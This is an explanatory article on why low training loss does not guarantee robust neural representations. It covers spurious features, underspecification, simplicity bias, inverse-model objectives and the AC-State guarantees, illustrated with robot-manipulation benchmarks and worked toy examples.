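# Why a low training loss does not guarantee a robust representation, and when auxiliary objectives help

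## What a robust representation is and how it is tested

In machine learning, a representation is the vector of numbers that a neural network computes from an input and passes to the part of the network that makes the prediction or decision. A robust representation still supports correct outputs when irrelevant features of the input change, such as the background of a photograph or the paint on a wall. Networks often achieve excellent training scores without learning a robust representation.

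Suppose a robot arm learns from camera images to put a cup in a drawer. All its demonstrations come from one room, where it nearly always succeeds. When someone repaints the wall behind the table, the arm starts to miss, even though the cup, the drawer and the camera haven't moved.

Real systems fail like this. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed only the textures of the table and the surrounding scene in a standard set of simulated tasks. The success rate of WorldVLA, a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions, fell from 79.1% to 14.5%, and that of the similar OpenVLA fell from 76.5% to 25.3%. A variant called OpenVLA-OFT lost under five percentage points, so the failure is not inevitable. *Mask World Model* (2026) tested policies on a real robot arm with unfamiliar tablecloth patterns. One policy succeeded in 3.8% of trials and another in 27.5%.

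A robot policy can fail in new surroundings even when the task itself is no harder. *Green Screen Augmentation Enables Scene Generalisation in Robotic Manipulation* (Teoh, Patidar and colleagues, 2024) kept every object in the same place relative to the robot across scenes, so the robot's motions did not need to change. Policies trained without image augmentation averaged 55% success in three new scenes. When the team filmed the demonstrations against a green screen and pasted random textures over it, the average rose to 91%, which shows that the task could still be solved from the images.

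### Encoder, head and loss

The encoder is the part of the network that turns the image into the representation. The head turns the representation into an output, here the movements of the arm. Training adjusts both to minimise a number called the training loss (or downstream loss), which for this robot measures the gap between its movements and those of the human demonstrator. With the same wall in every demonstration, a network that uses the wall and one that ignores it can reach the same loss. An auxiliary objective is any term that developers add in order to shape the representation:

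total loss = training loss + λ × auxiliary objective

where λ sets how much the added term counts.

The fault need not lie in the encoder. Fang, Zhuang and Miao (2026), in *SEVO*, taught a low-cost arm to pick up transparent bottles in one room, using two policies. They trained every weight of ACT, a small network that imitates demonstrations. In SmolVLA they left the vision encoder frozen, with its weights fixed, and trained little more than the module that produces actions. In other rooms with similar floors, ACT dropped from 75% to 30% and SmolVLA from 70% to 35%. SmolVLA's encoder had learned nothing from the training room, so its dependence on that room must have formed in the head. (The rooms also differed in furniture, lighting and clutter, so the wall alone cannot take the blame.)

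### Nuisances, spurious features and traffic lights

An irrelevant feature is a part of the input that should not affect the correct output. The tests in *GreenWAM* (2026), a world model for robots (a learned model of how the environment responds to actions), varied one property of the scene at a time. New background textures lowered success by 12% and a different table height lowered it by 8%. Only the background is irrelevant, because a table three centimetres higher requires the arm to take a different path.

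Irrelevant features come in two kinds. A nuisance is statistically independent of the target, the output the network should give, in the training data. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) uses this formal definition. A spurious feature predicts the target in the training data, but not reliably where the model is used. Suppose the cup demonstrations come from many rooms. If wall colour has no relation to where the cup stands, it is a nuisance. If the cup stood on the left in front of every brick wall and on the right in front of every white one, wall colour is spurious because it predicts the correct movement only in rooms that follow this pattern.

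The stock example of a spurious feature is a classifier that tells cows from camels by the colour of the ground, because photos tend to show cows on grass and camels in deserts. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) discusses this example and another, in which a network meant to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to use a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, in slightly different positions at different hospitals. The paper also points out that statisticians use "spurious" more broadly, for any non-causal correlation. Tides and the brightness of the night correlate only because the moon affects both, yet the relation is stable and a model could safely use it. Robustness depends on whether the relation still holds when the model is in use.

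A spurious correlation is a property of the data, and a network may or may not use it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses the word "shortcut" only when the network does. For example, in a set of bird photographs, the background can be correlated with whether the bird is a landbird or a waterbird, whether or not a classifier uses the background.

The distinction between nuisances and spurious features matters for any remedy that discards information. Such a remedy can remove a nuisance without raising the training loss, but removing a spurious feature can raise it, because the feature helped the model fit the training data.

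An agent must also notice some features that it cannot control. *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car whose representation omits the colour of the stoplight. That colour belongs to the exogenous state, the part of the world that evolves regardless of the agent's actions. The colour of a wall does too, so an objective that keeps only what the agent can change discards both. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) uses mazes to make a similar point. Two positions that differ only in wall colour offer the agent the same possible futures, but two positions beside a door offer different ones if the door is locked in one case and open in the other, even though the agent's actions did not determine which it found.

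### Mutual information and the two added objectives

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing tells about another:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

Here H(A) is the entropy of A, the average uncertainty about it in bits, and H(A|B) is the uncertainty that remains once B is known. Suppose A is a light that shows red or green with equal probability, so H(A) is one bit. I(A;B) is one bit if the representation B always determines the colour, and zero if B is independent of it. If B is a guess at the colour that is right nine times in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. Many papers use natural logarithms and report nats, where one bit is 0.693 nats.

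The repainted wall is an odd case under this definition. A feature that never varies has zero entropy, so it shares no information with anything. The wall never changes in the training data, so it counts as a nuisance there, and the representation contains zero bits about it. The network can still compute something quite different when the wall changes. Mutual information depends on the distribution of inputs, so a value of zero on the training data does not guarantee a value of zero on data where the wall varies.

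One auxiliary objective meant to make representations robust is to train an inverse model, which predicts the action an agent took between two observations. Training the encoder through this model favours features of the image that help identify the action, such as the position of the agent's arm, over features that no action changes, such as the colour of the wall.

An information penalty grows with the amount of information the representation keeps about the input, while the training loss still rises if the representation loses anything the task needs. At the right strength, the penalty should remove information about the wall and leave information about the cup.

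### Four measurements and what each can miss

The most direct test changes the irrelevant feature and counts successes again. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on 100 undisturbed demonstrations per simulated task, then altered one factor at a time and ran 200 trials for each alteration. Visual changes, including a moved camera, cut ACT's success rate by about 29% on average. The drop was 8 to 10% for π0.5, a much larger model pretrained on web images. Yet ACT did better on undisturbed scenes, so an ordinary test would have ranked it above π0.5. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) reports a similar reversal between two policies, which scored 94% and 95% on clean tests but 58% and 50% under perturbation. Its perturbations include delayed actions, though, so that gap does not come from irrelevant features alone.

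Results from simulated tests of this kind partly carry over to real hardware. When Morgan and colleagues repeated five tasks on a real arm with ACT, simulated success rates correlated only loosely with real ones (R² = 0.49), but the relative effect of each change agreed to within about 12 percentage points on average.

An unchanged score can also be misleading, because the model may not be using the input that was altered. ACT's score hardly changed when Morgan and colleagues replaced its instructions with random words, and they suspect that it ignores the instructions altogether. When Fei and colleagues blanked out the instructions for OpenVLA-OFT, its success rate on one group of tasks was largely unchanged, but it fell almost to zero when they asked for a different object in the same scene. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) reports that hiding the scene completely made no difference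 to success on one cube-moving task. The controller needed only the representation of the goal image, so that task cannot test whether a model perceives the robot robustly.

Performance tests also don't show where a failure occurs, so researchers examine the representation itself. They can train a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, to recover a feature from the output of a frozen encoder. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (Pendharkar, 2026) used a probe in a miniature traffic-light task. A patch in the corner of a 12-by-12-pixel image shows a random bit that determines the correct action and that the agent cannot influence. After the encoder learned to predict its own next representation, a probe recovered the bit with 51% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding reward labels to the training raised the probe's accuracy to 100%.

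A probe can miss a feature that the encoder stores in a nonlinear form. For example, if a binary feature is 1 exactly when two coordinates of the representation have the same sign, a linear classifier may do no better than chance, although a slightly larger head could recover the feature without error. A successful probe shows that a feature is present, but not whether the head uses it. Deep Feature Reweighting, a method for repairing classifiers, assumes that a network has learned the relevant feature even when it mainly uses the spurious one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes this assumption as highly nontrivial and so far without theoretical support.

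An estimate of mutual information can detect a feature that is not linearly readable. It is harder to get right, though, and Rakelly and colleagues note that mutual information is difficult to estimate from samples and with high-dimensional inputs. A common method, InfoNCE, trains a second network to distinguish matching pairs from mismatched ones and gives a lower bound, so a low value can mean that the information is absent or that the second network failed to find it. Pendharkar checked the estimator on cases with known answers, where it gave about 0.69 nats for a fully recoverable bit and about zero for an independent one. In a second environment, one encoder had a probe accuracy of 52% but an estimate of 0.11 nats. This may reflect a little nonlinearly encoded information, or it may be noise, since the standard deviation over three runs was 0.09.

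The last measurement looks for collapse, the failure in which an encoder maps nearly all inputs to nearly the same vector. Encoders that learn by predicting their own future outputs are prone to it, because a constant output is trivially easy to predict. The participation ratio estimates how many directions the representations spread over:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal directions. Ten equal variances give 10, and a single dominant one gives about 1. Effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values, serves the same purpose.

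Byrd and colleagues computed the ratio for three world models on Reacher, a task with a thin simulated arm. LeWM predicts its own next representation, SMWM relies on an inverse model to prevent collapse, and CF-JEPA splits the representation into a controllable and an uncontrollable part. The distractors, irrelevant features added on purpose, were two coloured rectangles moving along the edges of the image.

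| Model | Ratio, clean | Success, clean | Ratio, distractors | Success, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 48.2 | 0.86 | 2.2 | 0.07 |
| SMWM | 3.7 | 0.66 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| CF-JEPA | 42.3 | 0.61 | 12.9 | 0.48 |

A fall in the participation ratio towards 1 does accompany failure here. But SMWM had a ratio of only 3.7 in clean scenes and still did slightly better than CF-JEPA, which had 42.3, so a low ratio alone is weak evidence of a poor representation. A high value is also weak evidence of a good one. Pendharkar's encoders that lost the traffic-light bit had effective ranks between 38 and 42, while an encoder with an effective rank of 3.3 kept the bit perfectly in a visually simpler environment. The participation ratio also does not depend on scale, so it stays the same if all the representations shrink towards one point in equal proportion.

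### Learning amid distractors and surviving a shift

The rectangles in the table were present in both training and testing, so there was no distribution shift, which is a difference between the inputs in training and those in use. LeWM's score of 0.07 therefore shows that it failed to learn amid clutter. The robot in the repainted room, by contrast, learned its task well but could no longer do it after the room was repainted.

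In *Ignorance is Bliss*, Tomar, Islam and colleagues (2023) trained on images with videos playing behind a simulated runner and tested without the videos, which is a shift between training and test conditions. Morgan and colleagues did the reverse, training without disturbances and testing with them. Papers tend to describe all of these as robustness, but their scores are not interchangeable.

When a feature is spurious, the choice of test can reverse the conclusion. If brick walls go with cups on the left in both training and testing, a policy that infers the cup's position from the wall will pass, and only a test that breaks this link will reveal the problem. When a feature is a nuisance, testing on familiar distractors at least shows that the encoder can find the signal among them, though it may have adapted to those particular distractors. As one check on this, Byrd and colleagues took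 a CF-JEPA model that had learned to push a block amid the rectangles and ran it without them, and success stayed at 0.87. Removing a familiar distractor is probably a milder change than adding one that was absent from training.

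## Why the training loss does not settle what a representation depends on

A simplified version of the cup and wall example shows the problem. Each image contains two bits, one for the object's shape (0 for a cup, 1 for a bowl) and one for the background (0 for white paint, 1 for brick). The network has to name the object, so the correct label is always the shape bit. But in the training images, every cup stands in front of a white wall and every bowl in front of a brick one. In training, the label therefore also equals the background bit, and the only images are (0,0) and (1,1).

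An encoder that keeps the shape can reach zero training loss, and so can one that keeps the background or one that keeps both. Suppose that the background later becomes a coin flip, so that half the images no longer match the training pattern:

| Encoder keeps | Head | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Reads off the shape | 100% | 100% |
| Background | Reads off the background | 100% | 50% |
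| Both | Weighs both equally, breaks ties at random | 100% | 75% |
| Both | Gives the background no weight | 100% | 100% |

The head that weighs both bits equally is always right when they agree and right half the time when they disagree, so it scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. All four networks would also score 100% on held-out images from the same rooms, so testing on those images would not distinguish them.

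Several separate causes can lead to this result, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

### Several rules fit the same data

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Those predictors may still behave very differently on data from other distributions.

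One of their examples is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, and the data determine only that rate. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives 0.2 per day, as does a β of 0.45 with a D of 4. Two such pairs can fit the early data identically but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. In the simulations, the pair that training returned depended on the initial value of D.

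The team then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, which differed only in the random seed. Accuracy was 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. A larger model, pretrained on many more images, reached 55.5% on the pixelated images, but its accuracy there still varied about eight times as much as on the ordinary images.

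The seed explains only part of this failure. All 50 copies fell to around 20%, partly because pixelation destroys detail, and the choice of seed shifted the result by only a few points either way. New seeds also sample only the solutions that one training procedure tends to find, which is why D'Amour and colleagues call their method a conservative indicator. If every copy learned the same bad rule, comparing the copies would not reveal it.

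Recent systems show the same pattern. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports on a speech recogniser built on a language model and trained with six different seeds. Across seeds, word error rates differed by up to 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings similar to the training data, and by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, which is outside the training distribution. With a larger model and three seeds, the differences were up to 0.06 and 2.66 points.

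A developer could train several copies of a network from different random seeds and keep the one that does best on a stress test. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines this idea for certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees that no small change alters the output. Among networks that recognize handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one test set also did well on a second, with correlations of at least 96.6%. On a dataset called Mars Frost, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%, so a seed chosen there for its results on one set of images may not do well on others.

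### Information that costs nothing

The training loss depends only on the network's outputs for the training inputs. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give an extreme example. A network learns to tell cats from dogs, and the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training image. The network could have learned "cat or dog", or the exclusive-or of "cat or dog" with the colour of that pixel. Both rules have zero training loss, but if the pixel turns yellow, the exclusive-or rule gets every answer wrong. Nobody seriously expects a practical network to fail this way, but the loss alone can't explain why it doesn't. The repainted wall is a less artificial example of the same problem.

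Keeping a feature also leaves the loss unchanged when the head ignores it. In the table, the encoder that keeps both bits has the same loss as the one that keeps only the shape, and with a suitable head it is just as accurate on random backgrounds. But its representation still contains the background bit, so if a developer later freezes that encoder and trains a new head on a few images from one room, the new head can learn to use the background.

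### Why gradient training tends towards simple features

Training does not choose at random among the rules that fit. For the cups and bowls, the choice can be worked out by hand. Write each bit as −1 or +1 and let c be the contrast of the background, so that the head receives the pair (s, cb), where s is the shape and b the background. The head is linear and its weights start at zero. Since s and b both equal the label in training, every step of gradient descent moves the weights in the direction (1, c). On an image where the two bits disagree, the output is then proportional to

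s × (1 − c²)

If c is below 1, the shape determines the prediction and accuracy on random backgrounds is 100%. If c is above 1, the background determines it and accuracy is 50%. If c is exactly 1, the two cancel and accuracy is 75%. The loss falls towards zero in all three cases, so a low loss does not determine whether the model relies on the shape or the background, but the contrast of the wall does.

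Features can differ in complexity as well as in strength. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify with it. They stacked pictures in pairs, with a handwritten zero above every car and a handwritten one above every truck. Either half was enough to identify the class almost perfectly. After training, they swapped the vehicles at random, and the networks' predictions did not change. When they swapped the digits, performance dropped to chance. Yet one of these architectures reached 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone.

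They also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer. One input separates the classes with a single cut, another needs two cuts, and the rest are noise. After training, the weights on the one-cut input are roughly √d times as large as those on the two-cut input, where d is the number of inputs.

The bias can be strong enough that a network relies on a simple feature even when complex ones would allow a lower training loss. In another of their datasets, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of many complex features could give 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data, although they learned the complex features perfectly when the simple one was removed. These datasets are constructed, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that real spurious features are simple.

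Simplicity cannot be the whole explanation, because networks also rely on the background when the shape is just as easy to use. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) studies tasks in which a linear rule based on the shape predicts the label perfectly, while the background usually but not always matches the label. It identifies two mechanisms that lead networks to use the background anyway.

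A classifier can depend on the background because training stops after a finite time, an effect called statistical skew. Suppose that shape and background agree in 90% of training images and are equally strong. The first gradient step adds weight to shape and background in the ratio 1 to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With unlimited training the background's share would vanish, but it shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving it takes roughly the square of the time already spent. A head with weights of 1 and 0.8 still classifies every kind of training image correctly, but it fails on images where shape and background disagree if the background becomes more than 1.25 times as strong as the shape.

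The other mechanism is a geometric skew. Gradient descent on data of this kind drifts towards the classifier that separates the examples with the smallest weights, and fitting more images takes larger weights. Classifying the majority by their background and fitting the few exceptions individually takes smaller weights than fitting every image by its shape.

Nagarajan and colleagues isolated the statistical skew by building a dataset in which every image appeared with both backgrounds, then duplicating the matching images until they outnumbered the others by ten to one. The duplication added no new images, but networks trained on the resulting dataset depended more on the background.

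The outcome also depends on the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which learns strong features before weak ones, with Muon, which learns them all at about the same rate. Muon is the faster optimiser, and DeepSeek used it to train its V4 model. The training images were handwritten digits, each with a bright pixel whose position also indicated the correct digit. When the digit and the pixel conflicted, the SGD network's predictions mostly matched the digit, while the Muon network's mostly matched the pixel. As the pixel became brighter, Muon overtook SGD in its best accuracy on images without the pixel. A bias towards strong features therefore helps when the relevant feature is the strong one and hurts when the spurious feature is.

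They also set up a task with seven input formats and seven output formats, and trained on only 14 of the 49 combinations. A network trained with SGD and one trained with a simplified form of Muon both fitted these 14 perfectly. The SGD network also solved the combinations it had never seen, while the Muon network had memorised the 14.

### When the loss favours the spurious feature

So far, the shape alone has been enough to reach the lowest possible loss. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this case, underspecification, from structural failure, in which a feature like the shape is not enough. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, in which case the best possible predictor on those data has to use the ink. The ink will not help when the network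 itself makes the diagnosis and nobody has marked the lesion. A blurred view of the cup would have the same effect in the two-bit example, as the section on information penalties shows.

More data can make this kind of failure worse. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A rule's total cost after N examples is

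cost = bits to describe the rule + N × excess bits per label

where the excess is the price of the rule's imperfect predictions. A complex rule overtakes a simple one once its savings per label have paid for its longer description. If it takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per label, the switch comes at 10,000 examples.

Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with two added cues. With little data, the networks relied on a simple shortcut, a colour that often matched the label. With more data, they switched to the shape of the digit. In a second set-up, the images carried watermarks from banks of patterns specific to each training environment. The watermarks predicted the label better than the digit did, but the network had to memorise the patterns to benefit. Reliance on the digit peaked at an intermediate amount of data, and with more data the network switched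 to the watermarks. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This strongly supports the account in this setting, but the rules compared each use a separate feature, and real features overlap.

### The same argument for an inverse model

An inverse model, which predicts the action between two observations, has a loss of its own, and that loss leaves the same freedom:

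loss = −log q(action | z_t, z_{t+k})

Here z_t and z_{t+k} are representations k steps apart, and q is the probability that the model assigns to the action the agent took. Suppose a video plays behind a robot arm. One encoder keeps only the arm, and another keeps the arm and the video. If the video is unrelated to the actions, both encoders allow the same minimum loss, because the head can ignore the video. Training the inverse model therefore encourages the encoder to keep the arm but not to discard anything else. A small encoder might still drop the video, but because of its limited capacity rather than the loss.

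With limited data, the video can even lower the training loss. If each video frame appears only once, a large network can memorise which action went with which frame, much as Marty's networks memorised watermarks. Playing a different video in every recording doesn't prevent this. Memorising stops being an efficient way to lower the loss only when there are enough recordings.

Tomar and colleagues give some evidence that an inverse loss alone is not enough. With expert demonstrations and videos playing behind a simulated runner, policies built on a multi-step inverse model had an average return of 24.7, compared with 106.0 when they added a learned mask and a penalty on how much of the image it let through. Returns do not measure what the encoder kept, but the penalty should matter most if the plain encoder had been keeping too much of the image.

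### The reply from varied data

This problem seems to call for better data before an extra objective. A single image of a bowl in front of a white wall rules out the background rule. Adding a cup in front of brick then leaves the shape rule as the only one that fits all four kinds of image, so the loss is sufficient without an added term. Teoh and colleagues used a practical version of this remedy when they pasted random textures behind their robot.

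Theory supports this too. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that in their tasks, once both skews are gone, a linear classifier trained by gradient descent does not rely on the background. In Marty's terms, the shape rule saves no bits on the original cups and bowls, because the background predicts every label equally well. If the shape takes more bits to describe than the background, more of this data will never make the model switch to the shape rule. The shape rule does save bits on mismatched images.

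The added data have to break the correlation, however, and more of the same will not do so. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, make this argument about language models that receive a reward only for a correct final answer. A model may get there through a shortcut, such as a familiar phrase in the question. Its error on new problems then has a lower limit of

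(1 − η) × δ

where η is the share of problem types on which the shortcut works and δ is the least average loss on the others. The number of training examples does not appear. The derivation is informal, and it assumes that the model has already settled on the shortcut. It therefore describes what follows from relying on one, and does not establish that language models do so.

A few images with mismatched backgrounds may not stop a network from relying on the background. If they make up 1% of the training set, the network can classify the other 99% by background and memorise the exceptions, as expected from geometric skew. Developers must also know which feature to vary. Random textures make a policy less dependent on how the wall looks, but the policy can still depend on the camera's position if the camera never moved during training.

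Even perfectly balanced data constrain only the model's output. The head has to ignore the background, but the encoder may still represent it. This may not matter if the encoder and head are always used together. It matters more when developers reuse the encoder, which is often why they want a good representation.

### A theorem about sparse rules

Aaronson and colleagues prove a result that makes the demand on the data precise. They call a rule k-sparse if it depends on at most k of the n input features. Let f be the true rule and h a learned rule that fits all the training examples, both of them k-sparse, and let A be the set of features that either f or h uses. If the training and test inputs have the same joint distribution on A, then with probability at least 1 − δ every such h has a test error of at most ε, provided the number of training examples m satisfies

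m ≥ C × (d + k log n)/ε × log(1/(δε))

Here C is a constant, δ is now the allowed chance of failure, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the rules are once the k features they use are fixed. The term k log n accounts for not knowing which features those are. Outside A, the test inputs may differ from the training inputs in any way. The proof is that neither rule depends on anything outside A, so the two disagree exactly as often in the test as in training.

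A second version requires only that the training and test distributions overlap. Any set of inputs, described by the features in A, that has a test probability of at least ε must have at least r times that probability in training. The bound on the number of examples needed then grows roughly as 1/r. Suppose a fraction q of the cup and bowl training images are mismatched, split evenly between the two kinds, and half the test images are mismatched. Then r is 2q. With 1% mismatched training images, r is 0.02 and the bound is about fifty times larger than with fully balanced data.

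In the original data, q is zero. If a network learned the shape, A contains only the shape, whose distribution never changes, so the theorem guarantees success. There is no guarantee for a network that learned the background, because A then contains both the shape and the background, and the mismatched images have zero probability in training. Sparsity does not help to choose between these two rules, since each uses exactly one feature, though it does exclude the exclusive-or with the red pixel, which needs two. A developer cannot check the theorem's condition from the training data alone, because that requires knowing which features the true rule uses.

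Aaronson and colleagues also ran a small test on census data, training models on Californians to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 and testing them on Texans. They varied how many of the 711 input columns a model used by penalising the size of its weights. With about 101 columns, accuracy (averaged over the two classes) was 87.5% on held-out Californians and 86.8% on Texans. With about 702 columns, it was 87.6% in California but only 77.3% in Texas. Selecting on California accuracy would have slightly favoured the model that did worse in Texas. Very sparse models also did poorly, with 81.7% in Texas from eight columns. The researchers present this as an association because they could not verify the theorem's condition on real data.

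Whether a rule is sparse depends on the list of features. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the underlying point in the 1940s with the word "grue", which here means green until 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. "Green" seems the simpler hypothesis only if green and blue are the basic concepts. Someone who started with grue and its counterpart (blue until 2030 and green afterwards) would need a date to define green. Similarly, the exclusive-or rule about cats and dogs would use a single feature if the input list included that combination.

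The paper partly removes this dependence by considering rules that depend on a few directions in the input space, each of which may mix many features, instead of on a few features. The guarantee still holds for suitably restricted rules, but the bound on the number of examples now grows in proportion to n instead of its logarithm. For an image, n is the number of pixel values, often more than 100,000, and a few pixels or a simple weighted sum of pixels cannot capture the shape of a cup. The theorem takes the features as given, but the encoder has to compute the features that would make "cup or bowl" a sparse rule.

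## What is proved about inverse-model losses

The simplest inverse-model loss uses two consecutive observations:

L₁ = −log q(a_t | f(x_t), f(x_{t+1}))

where f is the encoder, x_t the observation and a_t the action at time t, and q is again the probability that the head assigns to that action. The loss became well known in 2017 through a curiosity module by Deepak Pathak and three colleagues, which paid an agent a bonus for reaching situations whose outcome it predicted badly. An agent that predicts raw pixels could collect that bonus forever by watching leaves move in the wind. Pathak's team therefore predicted representations instead, and trained the encoder with the one-step inverse loss.

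Keeping the leaves in the representation cannot lower this loss, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the world splits into a part s that the actions affect and a part e that evolves on its own, and that the agent chooses its actions without regard to e. By Bayes' rule, the probability that action a led from (s, e) to (s′, e′) is

P(s′|s,a) P(e′|e) π(a|s) / Σ_b P(s′|s,b) P(e′|e) π(b|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the agent chooses a in s. The factor P(e′|e) appears in every term and cancels, so even a predictor that sees the whole image gains nothing from the leaves.

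The cancellation fails if the actions depend on e. Drivers brake at red lights, so the colour of the light helps to predict what a driver does next. The loss then favours keeping the colour of the light and anything else the driver reacts to (the section on small worlds gives measurements).

As the previous section explained, the encoder may still keep the leaves at no cost. It may also keep too little.

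### A cycle of six rooms

Six rooms, numbered 1 to 6, lie around a circular corridor. At each step the agent goes back one room, goes forward one room or stays, with equal probability. Suppose an encoder merges opposite rooms: 1 with 4, 2 with 5, and 3 with 6. Its three outputs form a smaller ring, and the outputs before and after a step still determine the action. An unchanged output means "stay", a move to the next output on the ring means "forward", and a move to the previous one means "back". The one-step loss is therefore zero, even though the representation doesn't distinguish room 1 from room 4 and the agent can control which of them it is in.

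A multi-step loss uses observations k steps apart and asks only for the first action:

L_k = −log q(a_t | f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}), k)

When k is 2 and the agent starts in room 2, it can reach room 1 by going back and then staying, or by staying and then going back, so the first action is equally likely to have been "back" or "stay". It can reach room 4 only by going forward twice. An encoder that merges rooms 1 and 4 cannot distinguish these cases, so all three first actions are equally likely. The same happens for every other destination, so the merged encoder does no better than guessing, with a loss of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. An encoder that keeps the six rooms apart averages about 0.97 bits. The two-step loss therefore penalizes the merging that the one-step loss allowed.

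Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, give this example without the "stay" action, which changes the conclusion. Every move then takes the agent from an odd-numbered room to an even-numbered one or the reverse. Rooms 1 and 4 differ in parity, so merging them loses only parity, and anyone who knows the starting room and the number of steps taken can recover the exact room from the merged output. A longer horizon would not separate the rooms either, because from any given start the agent can reach at most one of them in exactly k steps.

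Lamb and colleagues observed the harmful kind of merge on a physical robot arm. They moved the arm at random around a three-by-three grid with walls between some cells, and "stay" was one of its five actions. The one-step encoder merged the left, centre and right positions of the middle row, as the theory predicted. A probe recovered the arm's true position with 86.8% accuracy from this encoder and 99.8% from one trained with the multi-step method.

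### The exogenous block model

The proofs about multi-step losses need a precise version of the split between s and e. The usual one is the exogenous block model, which Yonathan Efroni and colleagues introduced in 2022. The state of the world is a pair (s, e), and its parts evolve separately:

P(s′, e′ | s, e, a) = T(s′ | s, a) × T_e(e′ | e)

Here s is the controllable state and e the exogenous state. Each observation can arise from only one pair (s, e), so a suitable encoder could recover either s or e from a single image. This condition would fail if the camera images did not show whether the gripper was holding anything.

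The controllable state s also includes things that the agent cannot change but that affect what its actions do, such as an obstacle in the arm's way or the locked door in the mazes of Bastankhah and colleagues. The exogenous state may be very large and may have strong patterns over time, like a film playing on a television.

Lamb and colleagues compare the split to a video game, whose engine tracks a small state while most of the files hold graphics and sound. The 2019 remake of a 1993 Zelda game has similar gameplay but takes up 5.8 gigabytes, compared with 8 megabytes for the original.

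### What AC-State guarantees

Lamb and colleagues call their method AC-State. Their theorem says that it recovers the controllable state exactly, under these conditions:

- There are finitely many controllable states, and the agent can get from any one to any other in at most D steps.
- The current controllable state and the action fully determine the next controllable state. The exogenous state may be random.
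- The policy that collects the data ignores the exogenous state, and it tries every action in every controllable state.
- Training minimises the multi-step loss exactly, with unlimited data and with k ranging from 1 to D.
- Among all encoders that minimise the loss, training returns the one with the fewest distinct outputs.

A policy that acts at random meets the third condition, although it may take impractically long to reach every state. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge that the first condition excludes continuous control and makes arms with many joints infeasible. It also excludes environments where a robot can break or get permanently stuck.

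The first half of the proof extends the cancellation above to k steps, showing that an encoder that outputs only s reaches the minimum loss. The second half shows, by induction on the number of steps, that no encoder can merge two controllable states and still reach that minimum. This holds for states one step from a common start because different actions led to them. For states h + 1 steps from a common start, the first action leads to an intermediate state. If both states are reachable in h steps from every possible intermediate state, the argument for h steps applies. Otherwise, some first action can lead to one of the states and not to the other, so an encoder that merges them predicts that action less accurately than it could by keeping them separate.

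The condition on the number of outputs is an information penalty that limits how much information the encoder keeps. The theorem needs this condition to remove the exogenous state, because the inverse loss sets only a lower limit on what the encoder keeps. An encoder that copies the entire image also minimises the inverse loss, so it would qualify without the condition.

In practice, Lamb and colleagues add a term that reduces the mutual information between image and representation, then round the representation to one of a fixed number of codes. They minimise the sum of these terms and the inverse loss, whereas the theorem is about the smallest encoder among those that minimise the inverse loss. A limit that is too tight can therefore remove part of the controllable state. In a maze with 68 controllable states, an agent with 50 codes explored 81% of the states, and its learned transitions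 had a 25% error. With 80 codes, it explored all the states and the error was zero.

Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) point out in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* that even the smallest encoder may not be unique. Their example amounts to a lamp that the agent can toggle or leave alone at each step, beside a light that changes from on to off or back at every step. One smallest encoder records whether the lamp is on, and another records whether the lamp and the light match. Whether they match changes if the agent leaves the lamp alone and stays the same if the agent toggles it, so the second encoder is just as good for inferring the action.

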